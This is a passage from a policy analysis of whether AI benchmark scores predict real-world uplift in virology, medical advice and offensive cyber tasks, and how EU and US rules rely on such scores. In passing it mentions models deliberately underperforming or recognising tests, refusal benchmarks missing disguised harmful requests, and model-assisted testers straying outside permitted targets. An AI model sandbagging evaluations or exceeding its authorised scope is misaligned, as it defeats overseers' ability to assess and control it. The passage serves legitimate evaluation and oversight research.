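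That figure is probably too favorable, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The counts also cover only the group with models, so they don't show whether the internet group chose better. But they do show that models selected partly for their scores on cloning questions often failed to help novices solve a cloning problem. Experts usually write benchmark items, and they use the right terms and include the necessary facts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and made several consequential mistakes that the newer models avoid. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

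Newer models still have trouble with whole procedures. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests complete designs for cloning experiments, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. The models could carry out many individual operations but often left out something necessary, such as a control. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 33% of the time. More attempts raise the chance of a correct design, but the user then has to recognise it, which is hard for novices.

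### The same generation of models on computer tasks

A second trial, also published in February 2026, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some with time limits of many hours. On the VCT, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 with the internet alone, while experts without models scored 0.222. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.413 with models and 0.104 with the internet alone.

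Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats this figure. It seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, or about 3.4 times. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

The design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, calls both studies randomised trials, but in the question-and-answer tests, ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability, but ten is a very small sample to generalise from. Another 47 people, all able to program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. A few participants found questions from two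 of the benchmarks posted online, so contamination can affect people as well as models.

On one long-form virology test, novices showed no gain from using models, scoring 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, so models couldn't help by finding it. The researchers had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions. The result illustrates how much uplift depends on what the comparison group has, but it is weak evidence of how difficult the task is for models.

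Both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in tasks can explain their different results, but model generation can't. On a question-and-answer test, a participant who copies the model's correct answer gets full marks, so the trial comes close to measuring the model's own score again. Novices with models often did worse than models working alone, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, participants who got a correct answer still had to carry it out.

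### What the Virology Capabilities Test predicted

A high VCT score predicted that novices with models would do well on the VCT, but it was a poor guide to whether they would complete the laboratory sequence. A high score alone therefore can't establish the rule-in claim that a model gives novices a practical ability to make viruses. If the target condition is a fivefold increase in the completion rate, the mid-2025 scores look like a false positive. If it is a 1.5-fold increase, the trial is too small to show whether they were a true or a false positive.

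A rule-out claim needs evidence that models with low scores give little help. Neither trial tested this, because everyone with models had access to some of the best available. The assumption is plausible for the VCT, since novices will struggle to get correct answers from a model that usually gets the questions wrong. But novices with models can sometimes outscore the models alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, they scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. The saturated biology tests also can no longer produce the low scores that a rule-out claim would need.

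The laboratory trial also tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training might gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The trial could therefore be a poor guide to the users most likely to succeed. METR (2026), an account by someone who helped run the Active Site trial, says that trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, partly because success on a novel design is harder to define.

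METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR acknowledges that the proposal also depends on a developer being able to tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

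Researchers can sometimes check benchmark answers physically without recruiting novices. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a laboratory robot. In three experiments, the robot followed them and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This is direct evidence that a correct answer to that type of item works in practice. It also suggests that hands-on skill could become less of a barrier for anyone with access to a robot. However, three successes with well-documented methods don't show that a robot could replace a person for the whole process.

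### Medical advice

In medicine, by contrast, developers use high scores as evidence that a model is good enough to advise the public. If people get less out of a model than its score implies, the score overstates the danger in virology and the safety in medical advice.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios describing a patient's symptoms, then named the relevant conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

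The models did much better alone than with people:

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model read the whole scenario and answered | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came largely from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The second drop came from participants choosing badly among the model's suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. The conditions that participants finally named were only slightly better, at 39% correct.

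The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used the models, so the models apparently made people worse at this. People in all four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56%.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They matched 236 questions from MedQA, which uses medical licensing exams, to the ten scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the matching questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Some of this is noise, because the question sets could be small. Only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario, so the score of a model that would get 80% of such questions right in the long run would have a standard error of 16 points. The comparison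 is also mainly between scenarios, and three models are too few to establish whether MedQA would rank a weak model below a strong one.

Simulated patients predicted real people's results little better than capability scores did. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient and consult each of the three models. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. If simulations tracked real use perfectly, real people would do 10 points better on a scenario where simulated patients did 10 points better, a slope of 1. For relevant conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard. For courses of action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33. One likely reason is that the simulated patients behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model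 and scenario, they chose the correct action either every time or never.

The trial took place in late 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing information out of people. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, without the fear or pain that could change how they asked for help. But exam scores still did not predict real results, which is a serious problem for anyone who cites them as evidence that medical advice will be safe, because the exam includes none of the steps where people and models went wrong.

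### Hacking exercises and real networks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in cybersecurity, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish, and gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. If that pattern is real, it is the reverse of the one predicted in the biology review. AI helped mainly in the first stages, where it may have given novices enough skill or motivation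 to continue.

These results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on the same exercises, using simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The agent solved each exercise in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The people in the trial had used chatbots and had up to eight hours.

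This demonstration had no randomisation or control group, but the earlier participants are a reasonable comparison because so few of them succeeded. It also shows why a trial that finds no effect can't support a rule-out claim for long. In the original trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it. An agent carries out the steps itself, so its score on an exercise is much closer to what a novice could achieve with it. The gap between scores and uplift may therefore shrink quickly for tasks that need only a computer.

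*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller human study, also found some benefit from model-written code. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at hacking tasks, and those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with the internet alone (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found a benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

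Hacking exercises usually give the attacker a target and a clear sign of success, but real networks provide neither, and their defenders respond. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, describes a study in which agents' success rates fell sharply in a broad environment without a predefined target. The cost of each successful breach rose to about double or slightly more. Some agents spread their efforts too thinly, while others kept repeating a method that had already failed.

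*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and an agent on a more realistic test network. Forty penetration testers, whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, worked in 20 pairs matched for experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, which the researchers had chosen partly for its high score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each tester had eight hours. Testers with the model found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, but they also went outside the permitted targets much more often. The highest individual score came from a tester without the model.

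When the agent worked alone with the same time and permissions, it failed to get into any of the network's internal machines. So a high benchmark score did not predict success on this network without a human. But an evaluator who based a rule-out claim on this autonomous attempt would have missed the model's uplift to a human. This was only one attempt, and the model was chosen partly because it rarely refused such work, so stronger agents might well get further alone.

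Attacks on real targets provide some evidence about those stronger agents. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect ExploitBench score and also produced working attacks on real software, though Irregular saw none succeed against fully hardened targets. Models have also entered real organisations' systems during tests, but those organisations weren't chosen to be representative, so the incidents can't provide a success rate to compare with a benchmark score. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, which would be more realistic but much more expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

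## How regulators use benchmark scores, and how one could be checked before use

Human trials and realistic cyber exercises take too long and cost too much to repeat for every model, so regulators often have to rely on benchmark scores. Few laws specify which benchmarks developers should use or how accurate those benchmarks have to be. The European Union has the most detailed rules, while American states mostly let developers choose their own tests and require them to publish what they did.

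### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can use benchmarks to find out whether a model has them. A score would therefore have to support a claim about how the model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, which is much easier than supporting a claim about harm.

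The act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, so benchmarks matter most for models trained with fewer. The Commission can itself designate one of these models as having systemic risk. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists the number of parameters and the training data as the first criteria.

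Under Recital 111 of the act, these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. In psychological testing, this requirement is called criterion validity. Recitals explain a law and don't create duties by themselves, but a regulator who tried to follow this one would have trouble finding a benchmark that strongly predicts systemic risk.

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The provision does not specify a benchmark. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is much more specific.

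### The Code of Practice

Developers who sign the Code agree to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is a rule-out claim, and the evaluations behind it must have three properties:

- Internal validity: the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer might show this with large samples, repeated runs, and measures to keep test data out of training.
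- External validity: the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the Code's most important requirement for judging deployment risk, but the Code gives its weakest examples for how to meet it. A developer may document the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. Documenting these differences doesn't show that the test results still apply in the real world. For example, a developer could accurately report that its refusal test contains only single requests in English and still have no evidence about other kinds of misuse.

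Other parts of the Code partly make up for this. Its list of methods includes human uplift studies as well as benchmarks, and developers must also do some open-ended testing. They must try to get the model's best performance, using at least the skill a relevant attacker would have. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments were. This comes close to requiring them to compare forecasts with outcomes.

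Developers must also send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If a judge had mislabelled 10% of the responses, five samples would include at least one mislabelled response only 41% of the time.

Benchmark scores matter most under the Code when a developer wants to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark, though the developer may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip outside evaluations for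 that risk.

This is a comparison claim used as a rule-out claim, so it depends on how well the earlier model was assessed. The earlier model may have gone through the full process, but it can also be one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Another problem is that the rule, read literally, would fail most models that are exactly as capable as their predecessors. Suppose two equally capable models each get about half the questions right on four independent benchmarks of 300 questions each. By chance, the new model will score higher on about half of the benchmarks, so it has only about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring no higher on all four. The margin of error for the difference on each benchmark is 8 percentage points. Allowing increases of up to 8 points would let most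 equally capable models pass, but also some that are noticeably more capable.

### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no tests or pass marks. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer that cites a low score as evidence that such a risk is small is making a rule-out claim about a very rare event.

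SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption might not protect a developer that called its model safe based on a benchmark it knew to be uninformative, though a court would have to decide.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. How much the audits improve the use of benchmarks will depend on what auditors check. An auditor who confirmed only that the developer ran the tests it had promised would approve even a worthless benchmark.

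An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary federal framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. NIST, the US standards institute, had already signed agreements on pre-release evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what role benchmark scores play in it.

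Thirty days is about 21 working days. The EU Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, so government testers would have time to run benchmarks and have experts attempt misuse, but not to run an eight-week laboratory trial.

| Rule | Role of benchmarks | Claim a score would have to support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Named in the text | Comparison: as capable as the most advanced models |
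| AI Act, Article 55 | Not named | Depends on the tests the developer chooses |
| EU Code, acceptable risk | One method among several | Rule-out: no unacceptable risk |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | Required | Comparison: no riskier than an earlier model |
| State laws | Developer chooses its tests | Usually rule-out: catastrophic risk is low |
| Federal early access | Unpublished | Unclear |

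### Official guidance on running benchmarks

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to benchmark evaluation. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

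A companion publication, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the larger universe of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 100 questions right on a 200-question benchmark and always gets the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a sampling error of about 7 points either way. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Claims about risk need at least the generalized figure, but the EU Code's rule for similarly safe models compares raw scores and leaves it to the developer to allow for measurement error.

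Researchers at Princeton University think the NIST draft doesn't go far enough. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, in which reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. It recommends running every task several times and reporting how severe the failures are as well as how common. The researchers are promoting their own reliability measures, but the recommendation to repeat runs is sound whether or not NIST adopts the rest.

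*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on NIST's draft. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The document advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, explain why a benchmark measures it, and check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't cover refusal tests, propensity tests, human uplift studies or how to interpret results. An evaluator who followed it could run a capability benchmark well, but would still have to work out what the score meant for a release decision.

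### How good the published benchmarks are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was fairly weak, such as designers suggesting that their benchmark better captured users' intentions. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed definition.

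Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, so the individual percentages could easily be off by several points. The 16% figure is a poor estimate for the tests in current system cards because the papers date from 2018 to 2024 and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment. But it does show that a regulator can't rely on acceptance at a leading conference to ensure that a benchmark is statistically sound.

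In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reached a more critical conclusion from weaker data. They gathered about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks by following the references and citations of one well-known critique and keeping only publications that were mainly about such problems. This is a reasonable way to catalogue what can go wrong, but it can't show how often problems occur because the publications were selected for discussing them.

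The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), the Commission's summary of the review, lists conditions for relying on a benchmark, including good documentation, clearly defined tasks and regular updates. It suggests that policymakers help assess which benchmarks meet these conditions. Medicine has had tools for this kind of assessment for years.

### How medicine appraises a test

QUADAS-2, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues published in 2011, is a standard tool for judging studies of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each of four parts of a study, called domains, as low, high or unclear. For the first three domains, they also ask whether the study applies to the question they want to answer. They don't add up the ratings, because one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent study.

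| Domain | What reviewers of a medical study ask | What they could ask about a safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers enrol a random or consecutive sample, and avoid comparing clear cases with healthy people? | Which models did the researchers use to check the benchmark? Did they include borderline models like those now up for release? |
| Index test (the test under study) | Did staff interpret the results without knowing the diagnosis? Did the researchers set the cut-off in advance? | Did the testers fix the items, prompts, number of attempts, judge and cut-off before seeing any scores? Do the items resemble the harm in the claim? Could the model have seen or recognised them? |
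| Reference standard | Is it likely to classify patients correctly? Did staff apply it without knowing the test result? | What shows that a model did or didn't cause harm? Did the people who decided this know its score? |
| Flow and timing | Did every patient receive the same reference standard, soon after the test? Did the analysis include everyone? | Did researchers follow up models with good scores as well as bad ones? Did they use the same version and safeguards both times? |

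Badly chosen models are therefore a problem of patient selection, and badly chosen items are a problem with the index test.

Reviewers can apply QUADAS-2 only if a study's report contains the answers to its questions. STARD, the checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues from which this analogy takes its terms, lists 30 things to report. They include the test's intended role, the reasons for the cut-off and whether the researchers chose it in advance, how they handled inconclusive results, a table of test results against the reference standard, and a diagram showing what happened to every participant.

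A diagram showing what happened to every test item would be useful for a benchmark. Suppose a capability test has 500 items and the testers discard 12 because of faulty answer keys. The model refuses 30, runs out of time on 8 and answers 270 of the remaining 450 correctly. Its score is 60% of the items it answered, 55% of all valid items, or 61% of valid items if refusals count as correct. If the cut-off is 60%, the result depends on which percentage the testers report, and a reader who saw only that one wouldn't know they had made a choice.

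### Appraising two claims

QUADAS-2 is meant for assessing studies, but nobody seems to have published a study designed to test either of the following claims. The ratings therefore apply to the nearest available evidence.

The virology claim is that a model with a low score on the Virology Capabilities Test will not help novices. To make this testable, suppose "low" means below 22%, roughly what experts scored without AI, and "help" means at least doubling the share of novices who complete the core laboratory sequence in the Active Site trial.

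The refusal claim is that a high refusal score on HarmBench shows that misuse will be rare. If "rare" means a small share of all conversations, misuse could be rare with almost any score. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, a model that refuses only half of these requests helps with misuse in 0.05% of its conversations. A more useful claim is that a model that refuses 98% of HarmBench requests will help with less than 2% of the harmful requests it receives in live use.

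| Domain | Low virology score rules out help to novices | High HarmBench refusal score shows misuse will be rare |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | High risk of bias | High risk of bias |
| Index test | Unclear | High risk of bias |
| Reference standard | High risk of bias | Unclear |
| Flow and timing | High risk of bias | High risk of bias |

**Patient selection.** Neither biology uplift trial included a low-scoring model or one near the cut-off. For refusals, the closest evidence is OpenAI's comparison of its difficult prompts with live use. That comparison covers a few successive models from one developer and uses a different benchmark, so it is also a poor match for the claim.

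**Index test.** The virology test has a fixed answer key, and graders can apply it without knowing how a model did in a trial. But nobody agreed on the 22% cut-off in advance, and a model could score below it by refusing questions or deliberately underperforming. A developer could address most of these problems by setting the cut-off beforehand and testing a version without refusal training. HarmBench's problems are harder to fix. Many of its requests are openly alarming, anyone training a model can access its public items, and its own classifier missed more than a third of harmful responses when they were written as stories.

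**Reference standard.** The laboratory trial was well designed, but so few participants finished that it couldn't reliably detect a doubling in that share. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. The trial would deserve a much better rating as a test for a fivefold increase. The computer-based trial found a large effect but is a poor substitute, because one of its tasks was the virology test itself.

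OpenAI's grader counted unsafe replies as a share of all replies, but the refusal claim is about the share of harmful requests that succeed. Checking that claim would first require finding all the harmful requests, including the disguised ones. The grader might do this well, but there is little evidence either way.

**Flow and timing.** Researchers ran the laboratory trial only on models with high virology scores, which is verification bias. The live data in OpenAI's comparison leave out several kinds of traffic, and rates drifted while each model was in use.

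More trials would strengthen the evidence for the virology claim only slowly. If researchers ran a trial on each of ten low-scoring models and found no meaningful help from any, up to 26% of such models could still give meaningful help, at 95% confidence. At Active Site's price, the ten trials would cost about $19 million. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on the reasoning that a model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems probably can't help a novice solve them. This is fairly persuasive for weak models, but it doesn't apply to the leading ones, which score far above 22%.

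No comparable argument supports the refusal claim, because a model's refusal of blatant requests gives little reason to expect that it will refuse disguised ones. A regulator should reject the claim, but a developer could still report that a particular version of the model refused 98% of HarmBench's requests according to a particular judge.

### How much weight scores should carry

One view is that benchmarks, which take few resources to run, should serve as a first screen. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) recommends reserving resource-intensive safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The International Network also considers automated tests particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool. The EU Code similarly allows developers to run lighter automated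 tests at set points during a model's life, followed by a deeper assessment if the results warrant one.

A screen has to be sensitive, because nobody looks again at the models it clears. If the earlier hypothetical benchmark screened 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, it would send 235 for deeper testing and miss 5 dangerous ones. If its sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.50, it would send only 215 and miss 25. Running fewer deeper tests would lower the programme's cost, so a regulator watching the budget might think the screening had improved. If the deeper tests can recognise a dangerous model, running them on a random 50 of the models that passed would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

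Screening by capability also tends to miss dangers that don't depend much on capability, such as the rule-breaking that PropensityBench measures. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues reduce this problem by combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

Others would use scores to settle some legal questions directly. A report in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a diverse set of existing benchmarks into a few capability measures, which regulators could use to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Every developer would face the same test and could predict the result. Training compute, the main alternative in Article 51, is also only a proxy, and arguably a cruder one. The proposal is strongest where the legal question is about capability and a positive result gives the developer more duties. Wrongly placing a model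 in the category would waste its developer's time and money but wouldn't endanger the public.

The opposing view is that scores should carry little legal weight. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that classification under Article 51 could become meaningless, and create a false sense of security, if the benchmarks don't measure the relevant risk. Eriksson and colleagues worry about disproportionate trust in benchmarks for similar reasons, though their conditions for relying on one imply that some could be trustworthy. If regulators gave scores little weight, they would have to rely more on something else, often the judgement of the developer's own staff and chosen experts, which outsiders can't easily check.

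The screening view seems the best supported. Regulators can reasonably require more tests or safeguards after a worrying score, even if such scores are often false alarms. But they shouldn't excuse a developer from further scrutiny because of a reassuring score unless someone has shown that the benchmark catches dangerous models. By that standard, the rule for similarly safe models is the EU Code's most questionable use of benchmarks, and the rule has to rely mostly on its other two conditions.

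### What happens when developers aim for the score

Once a score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to change it in the easiest way available. A measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison than most medical testing, because few patients try to fool their doctors.

Developers already spend heavily to raise their benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. That spending was for prestige, which comes from high capability scores. A law that attaches duties to capability gives developers a reason to score low. The two incentives partly cancel, because a developer would find it awkward to advertise a model as the best in the world and tell a regulator that it is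 mediocre. Developers have little to advertise in a model's knowledge about weapons, so nothing offsets the incentive to score low there. Customers and regulators both reward high scores on refusal benchmarks, so the pressure to train for the test is probably strongest on those.

A developer can also improve its reported results without changing the model, by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points more capable than its predecessor on each of ten benchmarks, and the measured difference on each has a standard error of 3 points. On any one benchmark, the new model has about a 25% chance of scoring no higher than the old one. The chance that this happens on at least two of the ten is about 75%. A developer that reported only those benchmarks would appear to meet the EU Code's test for a similarly safe model. If it had to report all ten, its chance of passing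 would be about one in a million. Regulators could prevent much of this selective reporting by having developers commit to a list of benchmarks before testing.

NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind test data, starting with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Blind data guards against memorised answers, but not against models recognising that they are being tested or having been trained on similar questions.

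Organisations can also treat completing the paperwork as the goal. NIST (2026) sought comments until October on another draft, a general evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights praises it for making organisations state their objectives before they decide what to measure. In the writer's experience, organisations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk.

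Anti-doping agencies also store samples for years and retest them when better methods arrive. Regulators could require developers to keep every released version of a model, so that later tests could reveal whether an earlier pass was deserved. This would make it riskier to optimise for a benchmark that was bound to be replaced. The incident reports that developers must now file in Europe and California could also reveal undeserved passes, although serious incidents should be rare and investigators won't always trace them to a model. The EU Code already requires developers to consider the accuracy of past assessments when setting safety margins. If the AI Office enforced that, a developer whose good scores had often preceded bad outcomes would need a larger margin for its next release.
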